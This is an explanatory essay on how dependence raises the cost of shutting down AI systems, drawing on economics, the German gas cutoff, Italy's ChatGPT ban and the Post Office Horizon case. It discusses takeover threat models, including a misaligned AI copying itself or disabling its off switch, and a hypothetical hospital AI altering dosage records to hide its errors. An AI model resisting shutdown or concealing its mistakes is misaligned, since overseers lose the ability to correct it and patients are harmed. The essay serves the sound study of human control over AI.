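# Having an AI off switch and being able to use it: how the cost of shutdown weakens human leverage

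## The difference between holding an off switch and being able to use it

Some researchers worry that a future AI system could take control of important parts of society away from people. They usually have in mind misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A common reply is that people can always pull the plug, because AI runs on computers that need electricity. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump making a similar argument, that people will "always have something to stop them". Whether this reply succeeds depends on two questions that are easy to confuse, whether a means of stopping the system exists and whether the people who hold it would use it.

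The most capable AI systems run across many machines, so, as Axios points out, there is no single plug. But people can turn off many machines too, and the argument that they can shut AI down is stronger when it includes everything that keeps AI running. AI systems need electricity from an external grid, and people run the power plants. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself as well.

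In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how long that protection will last. They debate when AI could become "self-sufficient", meaning that AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. The systems would have to run the mines, chip plants, power stations and repair shops themselves. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He doubts progress on robot hands, durability and repair, and on replacing knowledge that nobody has written down. If the chip industry's whole workforce vanished and left its machines and textbooks behind, he argues, a restart might take decades. Cotra replies that companies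 will train AI on those tasks because doing so is profitable, and that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware.

One of Lee's concessions matters more for leverage than the dates. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory make all the high-level decisions for a society, with people wearing cameras and earpieces carrying out its instructions, a decade or longer before robots could affordably replace those people. An AI could therefore take over well before it became self-sufficient. In the years between, it would still need human workers, who could withhold their labor. Lee doubts that people would put up with this arrangement, but that is a guess about what they would choose.

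People and AI also depend on each other. The grid that powers a data centre also powers the hospital across the road, and the hospital may itself rely on the data centre. People could stop AI because it needs them, but that leaves open what they would lose by doing so.

### The levers and who holds them

Call any means by which people can stop or restrict an AI system a lever. Several exist already, in different hands.

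| Lever | What it stops | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Everything in a building or district, AI or not | Data centre owners, power companies, grid operators |
| Data centre access | The servers on which a model runs | Cloud companies and data centre operators |
| User access | Use by one person, company or country | The developer, resellers, the customer's own administrators |
| Withdrawal of a model | The model, for everyone who reaches it through its developer | The developer |
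| Legal orders | Whatever the order covers | Courts, regulators, governments |
| Refusal to work with the system | Tasks that still need people | Employees, unions, professional bodies, customers |

Some off switches are quite fine-grained. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. At the other extreme, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation, which would give whoever issues the licences an off switch in the hardware. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that the think tank says they would need hardening against attackers, and that the countries with access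 to such chips would have to coordinate.

A power company can cut electricity to a data centre without knowing what runs there, but this will also stop many services unrelated to the dispute. The developer probably knows the most about a model's behaviour, but it also earns income from the model. Nor can a developer fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can keep running it.

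### Formal and usable leverage

Formal leverage is a lever that exists in law and in engineering, whether or not anyone would use it. Usable leverage is a lever that its holders could and would use in time, given the cost of stopping and the evidence they have. The cost of stopping, C, is all the harm that a shutdown itself causes, including harm to people who had no part in the dispute. A shutdown means stopping a deployed AI system from running or preventing its users from reaching it.

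Engineers and lawyers can check formal leverage by testing the switch and reading the contract. Usable leverage is harder to check because it depends on what particular people would do in a crisis, and it can disappear without any change to the switch.

People may be unwilling to use a working off switch if they depend on the system it would stop. A country that had handed its hospitals and payments to an AI might never shut it down, even if the AI obeyed every stop command instantly. Much of the technical work on off switches addresses a different problem, in which an AI prevents people from stopping it, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system built to evade them, according to Axios. Dependence could also help a misaligned AI that aimed to keep running, because it would not need to disable a switch that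 nobody was willing to use.

For someone to use a lever, at least five things have to be true at the moment of decision.

1. Somebody has the authority to give the order, and knows it.
2. That person learns of the danger while a stop can still prevent it. Once people and other software have acted on harmful outputs, turning off the source leaves the earlier damage in place.
3. They believe the evidence. A warning they half believe may only lead them to ask for another.
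4. They can bear the cost, both C itself and the blame for it.
5. They expect the stop to work. Few people will accept heavy damage in order to halt one copy of a system while other copies, or a rival's model, carry on doing the same thing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, gives a similar but shorter sequence: detect, understand, decide, intervene. It adds that intervention need not wait for full understanding, since automatic limits can act on a warning signal before anyone has explained it. A person still faces the fourth condition under such limits, but earlier, because they have to accept the cost when they set the limit.

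People will use the lever only if all five conditions hold, so modest doubts about each one compound. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, people would use the lever about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). These numbers are invented, and the conditions affect one another more than the calculation suggests. A higher cost makes the holder want stronger evidence, which takes time to gather. A rise in C can therefore cause the second and third conditions to fail as well as the fourth, even if the danger and the switch stay the same.

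Suppose a group of six hospitals runs its drug orders, bed allocation and surgery schedules through one AI system. The contract lets the medical director suspend the system at any hour, and no law prevents it. Engineers test the switch every quarter, and it has always shut the system down in under five minutes. One Friday evening, the supplier warns its customers that the model has altered dosage records at a hospital elsewhere, apparently to hide its errors. The supplier estimates a one in twenty chance of the same thing happening at the group's hospitals.

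The director has the authority to shut the AI down, the warning has come early, and she has no reason to doubt the switch. But the group scrapped its previous ordering software two years ago, and most of the pharmacists who could have run the wards on paper have since left. Her staff tell her that a shutdown would close two emergency departments for the weekend and cause about three deaths. Those deaths would be traced to her order, while the AI is probably doing no harm, and if it is, the supplier will share the blame. She asks for more evidence and is still waiting for it on Monday.

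Every formal condition held all weekend. The director may even have chosen well, since a one-in-twenty chance of harm can weigh less than the near-certain harm of stopping. If the group had kept the old software running as a fallback that could take over the work when the AI stopped, and staff had practised on it every month, a shutdown would have meant only a slow and irritating weekend. With the same warning and the same switch, she would have stopped the system within the hour. She lost her leverage in the first version because of a decision two years earlier to save money on old software, and probably nobody in the room thought of it as a decision about control.

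### Where the idea comes from

That gap between when control is easy and when people want it is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify interfering. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

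Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, the car was very hard to change. This is because technologies grow to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many, as *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains. Collingridge advised people to keep other options open and to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, which he called corrigible. AI researchers now use the word differently, for a system that does not resist correction. Genus and Stirling infer from Collingridge's advice that many small units leave more room for manoeuvre than a few very large ones. By that reasoning, a hospital group with a single AI system has less room to change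 course than one with several smaller systems.

Croy reasonably objects that corrigibility costs money, and if nobody can predict a technology's harms early on, nobody can say how much corrigibility to buy, since the errors it would help correct may turn out to be trivial. Croy answers that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so some rough forecasting is possible and necessary. AI seems to fit that description. People have been predicting a loss of control for decades, before any such event, and they disagree about how likely it is. The early problem with AI is therefore mainly that not everyone accepts the warnings, and how much to spend on fallbacks depends on whose forecast one believes.

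In April 2000, Wired (2000) published the starkest version of the claim in an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mail bomber known as the Unabomber, in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make. At that point, Kaczynski wrote, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Those words are often credited to Joy. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the extract when Joy's own main concern was technology that copies itself destructively.

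Suicide is the limiting case of the cost of shutdown, C. If C is as bad as the worst thing the AI could do, no evidence would justify a shutdown. In most real decisions C is far lower, and the passage doesn't cover those. It also leaves open that people might keep control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could make an AI off switch too costly to use. Companies that decline to rely on AI fall behind those that do. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, keeping up takes still more AI, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. As this happens, the paper argues, "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". It compares the result to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. The comparison is apt, but grid operators short of supply do cut off some districts in turn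 to save the rest, so people may still be able to stop parts of a system that is too costly to stop all at once. The paper does not measure how far this dependence has gone.

People can also lose leverage without any rise in the cost of using it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Strikes work because employers cannot easily replace the strikers, and human soldiers can refuse orders. As AI takes over these roles, people may keep the legal right to strike or vote but achieve less and less by using it. This matters for the last row of the table and for the strong form of the pull-the-plug reply. Refusing to work gives people much less leverage over an AI that needs a few thousand workers than over one that needs millions. Cotra thinks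 an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people to fill the gaps, while Lee suspects it would need tens of millions, because somebody has to be on site when, for example, a machine fails at a mine in Chile.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on an AI rebelling, and neither does that of Sienicki and Sienicki, who state the distinction most plainly. They write that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. Their analysis is conceptual, and lists dependence and independent fallback capacity among the factors that determine whether people can intervene, without quantifying either. It is also less pessimistic than the earlier work. They say that switching a system off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings,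 and that where dependence has made it costly, fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can reduce that cost.

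## What it costs when an AI service disappears

Economists can measure part of the cost of stopping, C, by estimating how much output a company or country loses when it can no longer get something it uses in production, such as gas, electricity or AI. This method leaves out harm that doesn't appear in output, such as the three deaths in the hospital example, so it understates C wherever lives depend on the system.

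### From a share of costs to a loss of output

The simplest estimate of lost output multiplies the input's share of production costs by the fraction of the input that is lost. If AI makes up 5% of companies' costs and they have to make do with 10% less AI, they lose about 0.5% of their output. This works for small cuts because companies give up their least valuable uses first, and those are worth roughly what they cost.

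An input's share of spending understates the loss from a shortage when nothing can replace the input in time. Tyres are a small part of the price of a car, but a car factory that runs out of them soon has no finished cars to sell. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) shows how large the difference can be, using German natural gas. Gas made up about 1% of Germany's national expenditure before 2022, so going by the share, a 20% cut in gas would lower output by 0.2%. If every process needed gas in a fixed proportion, the same cut would lower output by 20%.

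Most real cases lie in between, and economists describe them with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI becomes 1% more expensive relative to everything else, producers use about σ% less of it relative to everything else. At σ = 0 they cannot replace it at all. With AI in the place of gas, the production function that Moll and colleagues use is:

Y = [ α^(1/σ) · A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

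Y is output, A is the amount of AI, and X is every other input, such as workers, machines and ordinary software. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how important AI is. Economists call this a constant-elasticity production function because σ stays the same however much AI people use.

Let s be AI's share of costs before the shutdown. As long as companies pay for AI what the last unit of it adds, s is also the first term's share of the sum in the brackets. A complete shutdown sets A to zero, which removes that term and leaves 1 − s of the sum. If X stays the same, the share of output that survives is:

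(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)), for σ above 1

If AI accounts for 5% of costs and σ = 2, the exponent is 2 and a shutdown cuts output by about 10% (0.95² ≈ 0.90), twice AI's share of costs. If σ = 1.25, the exponent is 5 and the loss is about 23%.

When σ is 1 or less, the formula no longer applies, and the production function gives an output of zero after a complete AI shutdown. The zero is better read to mean that work stops until somebody finds another way to do it. Output can literally fall to zero in a single process that nobody can run without AI, but not in a whole economy, since every economy ran without ChatGPT until late 2022.

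Losing half of the AI is a very different matter from losing all of it, as the same function shows for a cost share of 5%:

| σ | Output lost if half the AI disappears | Output lost if all of it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (other inputs replace AI perfectly) | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1 | 3.4% | Everything |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | Everything |
| 0 | 50% | Everything |

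The values in the middle column barely change until σ is well below 1, so a partial stop can cost little even where a complete stop would be ruinous.

Time matters as much as the amount, because σ grows as people adapt, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Nobody can convert a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, but a German manufacturer did it in a matter of months. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of energy studies that puts the elasticity for natural gas at about 0.18 within the first year and 0.68 after that. When an AI service disappears, staff can do little on the first day except wait or work by hand. Within a week or two they may have moved to a rival's model, and within a year their employer can hire people, retrain them and rewrite its software.

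C therefore depends on how long the stop lasts. If σ were 1.25 for the first month and 2 for the other eleven, a year without AI would cost about 11% of the year's output. A complete one-day standstill would cost only 0.3%, though in a hospital that first day might be the most harmful part of the stop.

The weak point of this analysis is σ. Bachmann and colleagues admit that it is hard to measure, especially for cuts much larger than any in the data, and small errors near σ = 1 greatly change the result.

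### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 Germany unintentionally tested the method. It had been getting about 55% of its gas from Russia, and after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germans argued about whether they could manage without it. The chief executive of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, asked whether the country wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Two studies, one funded by the trade union federation and the other by a business association, forecast that output would fall by 12%. Many people feared a cascade in which a lack of gas would stop the glassworks, a lack of glass would stop the bottling of medicines, and the damage would eventually reach the hospitals.

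On 7 March, less than two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann and colleagues published an estimate that Germany would lose between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. They assumed that Germany would still be 30% short of gas after finding some other suppliers and burning coal instead of gas in its power stations. A detailed model of 40 countries and 30 industries gave a loss of only 0.2% to 0.3%. They distrusted such a small number, so they also ran a simple production function with σ = 0.1, lower than most published estimates, and got a loss of 2.2%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was "irresponsible" to rely on such models, and the government kept buying Russian gas.

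Russia then cut Germany off anyway. It throttled the main pipeline in June 2022 and closed it at the end of August, and explosions destroyed it in September. Moll and colleagues reviewed what followed. German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, despite shrinking by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germans used about 20% less gas than in earlier years, and industry used 26% less. If industry had been unable to replace gas, its output would also have fallen by about 26%. Production fell by almost 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper, but only slightly in the rest of industry, and the cascade did not happen.

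Germany could replace Russian gas more easily than industry had claimed, mainly because other countries sold gas too. Russian deliveries fell by an amount equal to 41% of Germany's usual consumption, and extra imports from Norway, the United States and elsewhere replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Many of these imports came through Dutch, Belgian and French terminals. German companies could also import products that take a lot of gas to make. About 300 products account for some 90% of industrial gas use in Germany, and most are widely traded. BASF, for example, cut ammonia production at its main German site and made more at its plants abroad.

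Prices also helped. The government paid households and companies a lump sum based on their past gas use instead of capping the price, so each unit of gas they didn't use still saved them its full market price.

Industry leaders were partly right. Moll and colleagues point out that a manager who says a particular furnace cannot run without gas is usually correct. The mistake is to assume the same of a whole economy, which can buy the furnace's product elsewhere. They add that lobbying would also explain some of the alarm.

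Two of the three also wrote the original forecast, so they are assessing their own work. They concede that their model left out how high energy bills reduce other spending, which they now consider its biggest gap. GDP growth is also an imperfect test, since nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, and it misses some of the harm. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, although gas prices had already been rising since mid-2021. Even so, the 12% forecasts were far off, since they could be right only if Germany would have grown by about 12% with Russian gas.

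An exaggerated C can deter people from using their leverage as much as a real one can. In the spring, Germany could have stopped importing Russian gas but chose not to. Moll and colleagues calculate that if it had stopped on 1 April, its storage would still have been about a quarter full at the end of the winter. The government held back because of what it believed a stop would cost, and much of that belief came from companies that would have paid for it.

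The German case is less reassuring about AI than it looks, because Germany lost only one gas supplier and had months to prepare. The closest AI equivalent is losing one company's models with plenty of warning. Losing all AI at once would be more like losing every gas supplier in January. Germany could also fill its gas storage beforehand, but a company can't stockpile an AI service, although it can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public.

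### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT for violating privacy law, and Italian users lost access for about four weeks. This let economists compare programmers in Italy with programmers in countries where access had not changed.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracks hourly activity on GitHub, where programmers store and publish code. Before the ban, Italians released new versions of their software about as often as the comparison group. They released less often on the first two working days after the ban began, then recovered quickly. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no significant overall effect, though less experienced programmers did better during the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity.

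These results differ, but none suggests a disaster. One reason is that the ban did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. Anyone who wanted ChatGPT itself could get around the block. *Beyond Code* has to count those people as cut off, so its figure is probably too low. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had reorganised their work around it. Programmers in 2023 used a chatbot to help them write code, whereas many now leave whole tasks to an agent.

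Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during the ban, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value relative to those with less. Share prices reflect profits expected over many years, so the 9% doesn't measure what companies lost from four weeks without ChatGPT. Investors may have been worrying about a long ban or stricter rules to come.

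### Outages as experiments

AI services also fail by accident, and these outages are useful to researchers because nobody chooses when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that US share trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, the team used eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level.

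The drop came about half an hour into an outage and was larger for companies that had published news that day. Investors were apparently using ChatGPT to make sense of the news but didn't need it to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a smaller effect among private investors, whose trading volume fell by 5.6%, and no effect in a placebo test.

These studies are good evidence that people relied on ChatGPT within months of its launch, but poor evidence about C. An investor who puts off a trade until the afternoon may have lost nothing, and waiting is often the best fallback in a two-hour outage. In a long stop, postponed work piles up and waiting no longer helps, but people also have time to find a replacement, which hardly anyone bothers to do for two hours. Because the backlog raises the cost and replacements lower it, nobody can work out the cost of a month without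 AI by multiplying up the cost of an afternoon.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to give up all language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted rougher writing than usual. They also underestimated how long work would take, and one had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some turned to other people for help, and two found them more useful than the chatbot. A study of ten volunteers can't establish a figure for C, but it does show that much of the cost takes the form of worse or missing work, which output statistics may not capture.

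One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due that week. METR (2026) had the same problem on a larger scale. It paid 57 experienced programmers to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. AI appeared to cut the time needed by 18% for programmers from an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. But 30 to 50% of the programmers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR concludes that its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. Any voluntary rehearsal of a shutdown is likely to have this flaw, since the people with the most to lose stay away or bring only the work that is easier to do without AI.

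### How far work relies on AI now

Widespread use of AI does not by itself make stopping disruptive. In Denmark, most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had introduced chatbots, and workers reported benefits. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of this use to official records and found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, ruling out effects of more than 2%. If starting to use chatbots changed so little, stopping then would probably not have changed much either, unless workers had lost skills in the meantime. But hours and pay don't measure output, and these records end before AI agents became common.

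Programming is the best place to look for something stronger, because AI use has gone further there than anywhere else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub users from 2022 to 2026. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the code and decide when to publish it. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not increase.

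Reversing those figures gives a rough cost of stopping. If these programmers returned to their old output, they would make about 64% fewer changes to code but publish only about 23% fewer releases. An estimate of C based on the amount of code that AI writes would therefore be far too high. The calculation assumes that people can go back to working as they did before, which becomes less likely the longer they have worked with AI.

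Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, well below 1. Their σ measures how well AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage, such as review. It is low because no amount of extra code makes up for a shortage of reviewers. The effect of a shutdown depends instead on how well people can replace AI at writing the code, which σ does not measure. Programmers could do that work in 2022, though more slowly, so the low estimate doesn't mean that software production would end without AI.

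Most of these measurements concern programmers and investors, whose lost work is easy to measure and can usually be done later. They are a poor guide to the effects of an outage at an ambulance service or a benefits office, where a delay of a few hours can do irreparable harm.

### Losing one model and losing all of them

Customers of AI services already face frequent interruptions. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Ookla's analysis of problems that US users reported on its Downdetector site. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. Across four major AI apps, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, or more than two in every five days that quarter. Some of the increase may reflect a larger number of users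 reporting problems.

When one AI service fails, its users can often turn to another. The switching cost is what they lose by doing so, and the exit cost is what they would lose by no longer using AI for the task at all. Studies of the outages and the Italian ban mostly measured something close to the switching cost. A study of the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 would too, because the shutdown removed only one frontier model.

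The protection that rivals offer depends partly on the size of the supplier that disappears. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (Amplifying, 2026) traced 136 million pieces of work on public GitHub to particular AI coding agents and found that Claude Code had produced 77% of them. This share is approximate because the units differ between products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together account for nearly 80% of all use of language models, according to *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026). One programmer can switch to another agent in an afternoon, but if everyone who uses the largest agent tried to switch at once, its rivals might not have enough computing capacity to serve them all, and some would be left without an agent.

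Competing AI services can also disappear together, because products from different companies may run on the same underlying model or in the same data centres. Oh and colleagues note that in November 2025 a failure at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services around the world. The broadest ways to shut down a model, such as cutting the power to a district full of data centres, would likewise stop many of the models people would have used in its place.

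## How dependence builds up: switching costs, old systems and lost skills

Italy's ban on ChatGPT did little damage partly because it came so early. After four years of use, the same ban would probably have done more, even if the chatbot had never improved, because users would have connected it to other software and let their older ways of working lapse. For this reason, the cost of stopping, C, tends to rise with time. How fast it rises depends partly on whether people have to give up one supplier's product or AI altogether.

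### Why people stay with a system they would not choose again

Economists who study switching costs have mostly looked at the choice between suppliers. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) survey this research. Switching costs arise when an organisation has invested in things that work only with its current supplier, such as staff training or connected software, and would have to pay for them again with a new one.

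Suppose a better system would save the organisation an amount g each year for T years, and moving to it would cost M once. Money saved later is worth less than money saved now, so the organisation discounts each year's saving at a rate r. It stays with the worse system if:

g/(1+r) + g/(1+r)² + … + g/(1+r)^T < M

Suppose an insurer handles its claims with an AI system, and switching to a rival's system would cost £3 million but save £400,000 a year for ten years. The savings add up to £4 million, but at a discount rate of 8% they are worth only £2.68 million today, so the insurer is right to stay with its current system. If its managers looked only three years ahead, they would count just £1.03 million of savings and would stay even if switching cost £1.1 million.

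The cost of moving, M, also grows. Suppose moving would have cost £1 million when the insurer installed the system. Each year the insurer connects the system to something else, such as its payments or its fraud checks, which adds £500,000 to that cost. After three years, moving would cost £2.5 million and still be worthwhile. After four, it would cost £3 million and no longer be worthwhile, even though the rival's product is as good as before.

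Farrell and Klemperer describe how suppliers compete hard for customers who are still free to choose, often with low introductory prices, because they can charge more once those customers would find it expensive to leave. Low early prices also lead customers to hand over work that people would otherwise have kept doing.

The insurer's gain from leaving, g, includes the harm it would avoid, so a serious enough danger would justify any move. But a company normally counts only the harm to itself. If a faulty claims system mostly hurts policyholders who never find out, g stays small and the insurer has little reason to leave.

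### Increasing returns and the QWERTY dispute

Users can also lock one another in. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people adopt them. Suppose half of new customers prefer AI system A and half prefer AI system B, in each case by £10 a month. Each existing customer makes a system worth 10p a month more to each new customer, because there are more tutorials, add-ons and trained staff. Once A leads by more than 100 customers, even people who would have preferred B choose A. If customers arrive in random order, one system will eventually get such a lead by luck, and it may be the worse of the two.

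The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with a layout from the 1870s although a better one existed. He cited US Navy tests from the 1940s, in which the cost of retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout was recovered within ten days of work. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the Navy tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak, who held the patent, was probably involved in them. They preferred a 1956 government test, in which retrained typists took about a month to regain their old speed and then improved no faster than QWERTY typists given the same extra practice.

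Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, thousands of employers ignored an easy profit for decades. It is more likely that g was small. An old system's survival therefore doesn't show that its users are trapped, since they may have little reason to leave.

For control over AI, however, it hardly matters whether the early choice was a mistake. A hospital that depends on an excellent system loses at least as much when the system stops as a hospital that depends on a mediocre one.

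Arthur's mechanism probably does little to lock a company into one AI supplier, because two companies can do business while using different models. It may do more to lock companies into using AI at all. An insurer that went back to human claims handlers, for example, would be too slow for the garages and lawyers who file their claims with AI.

### Leaving a supplier and leaving AI

The insurer's £3 million is a switching cost. Its exit cost (what it would pay to handle claims without any AI) is much higher. Suppose it would need 300 more claims handlers at £50,000 a year each, and would save £2 million a year in AI fees. Exit would then cost a net £13 million a year, or about £87 million over ten years at the same discount rate, not counting the months needed to hire and train the handlers. These numbers are invented, but in many uses of AI the exit cost would probably be much larger than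 the switching cost, because the user keeps paying it for as long as it goes without AI.

The two costs can vary separately, and they give people leverage over different things:

| | Low exit cost | High exit cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low switching cost** | People can stop one model or all of them. Example: an AI that tidies up office emails | People can stop any one model, but not all at once. Example: the insurer, if it could change models in a week |
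| **High switching cost** | No rival can step in, but people or ordinary software can. Example: a specialised scan reader in a hospital whose radiologists still read scans daily | People can stop neither without heavy damage. Example: a custom system that replaced both the old software and the staff |

If one company's model is faulty, its users face the switching cost of moving to a rival. If every frontier model shares the fault, perhaps because developers train them in similar ways, users face the exit cost of doing without AI. The US military's reluctance to give up Claude in 2026 was about the switching cost, since nobody was asking it to stop using AI.

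The cost of switching from one AI model to another is different from the cost of giving up AI altogether, but people often use evidence about one to argue about the other. The many competing models show that switching is easy, but not that society could stop using AI. Nor does the enormous cost of losing all AI mean that a government cannot restrain one developer.

### The Post Office and Horizon

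An organisation can keep using an old computer system long after it wants to stop. The government-owned British Post Office records sales and cash in its branches on a system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu runs under a contract dating from July 1999. Faults in Horizon created false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers based on its figures.

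In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had been unreliable. Its *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults and the years they occurred. According to a lawyers' summary of the judgment in the Post Office Inquiry's *Email chain between Ben Float, Tom Aldred, Richard Watson and others*, the court found the version used until 2010 "not robust" and the reliability of its successor "questionable". More than six years after the ruling, branches were still using Horizon.

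According to the same summary, experts in the case agreed that the version in use by 2019 was relatively robust. Earlier versions had done most of the harm, so the Post Office had less to gain from replacing the software than the scandal suggests.

The Post Office still tried to replace Horizon with its own system, New Branch IT, which was due by March 2024 at a cost of £200 million. After delays, the project could cost up to £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. In 2025 the Post Office abandoned it and decided to buy a system from outside suppliers instead. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* puts the budget for that at £492 million.

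That left the Post Office dependent on Fujitsu for longer. In November 2025 it extended the contract to March 2027 for £41 million, and warned that it might need another six to twelve months. Its notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), explains why nobody else could take over in time. Horizon combines five systems, for banking, government services, mail, retail and other financial services, and is written in outdated versions of programming languages. No product on the market could replace it without a lot of adaptation. To switch, the Post Office would also have to move its data, pay for two systems at once and risk losing know-how. The contract has grown from about £847 million to £2.48 billion.

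The procurement rules cited in the notice allowed the Post Office to extend the contract without a competition only if changing supplier was impractical, so it had good reason to stress the difficulties. But the failure of its own replacement system suggests that the difficulties were real.

In 2026 the Post Office hired the consulting firm Accenture to take over Horizon from Fujitsu and help build its successor. According to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, the handover includes moving "key people", which suggests that running Horizon depends partly on what Fujitsu's staff know. By August the Post Office had signed up all its suppliers but was still working out the timetable for introducing the new system in phases, according to its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*.

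All of this is evidence about switching costs. It doesn't show the exit cost, because nobody proposed that more than 11,500 branches go back to paper. Even so, after six years the Post Office had not managed to replace Horizon, despite a court ruling, public outrage and its own wish to do so.

Other public bodies are in a similar position. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten of the government's old computer systems that most needed replacing. The oldest, which the Treasury used for taxpayer data, was about 51 years old. Three of the ten agencies had no written plan for replacing theirs.

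Moving too quickly can be expensive as well. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts off the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, over one weekend. Many customers could not get into their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The failure cost TSB £330 million that year, and about 80,000 customers left. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million. Failures like this give managers a good reason to put off their own migrations, and while they wait, more connections to the old system are built.

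### Whether people lose the skill to work without AI

An AI system becomes harder to shut down if fewer people are able to take over its work. Staff turnover alone can cause this. If 10% of an organisation's trained staff leave each year and it trains no replacements, fewer than half remain after seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Whether those who stay get worse at the work is more disputed.

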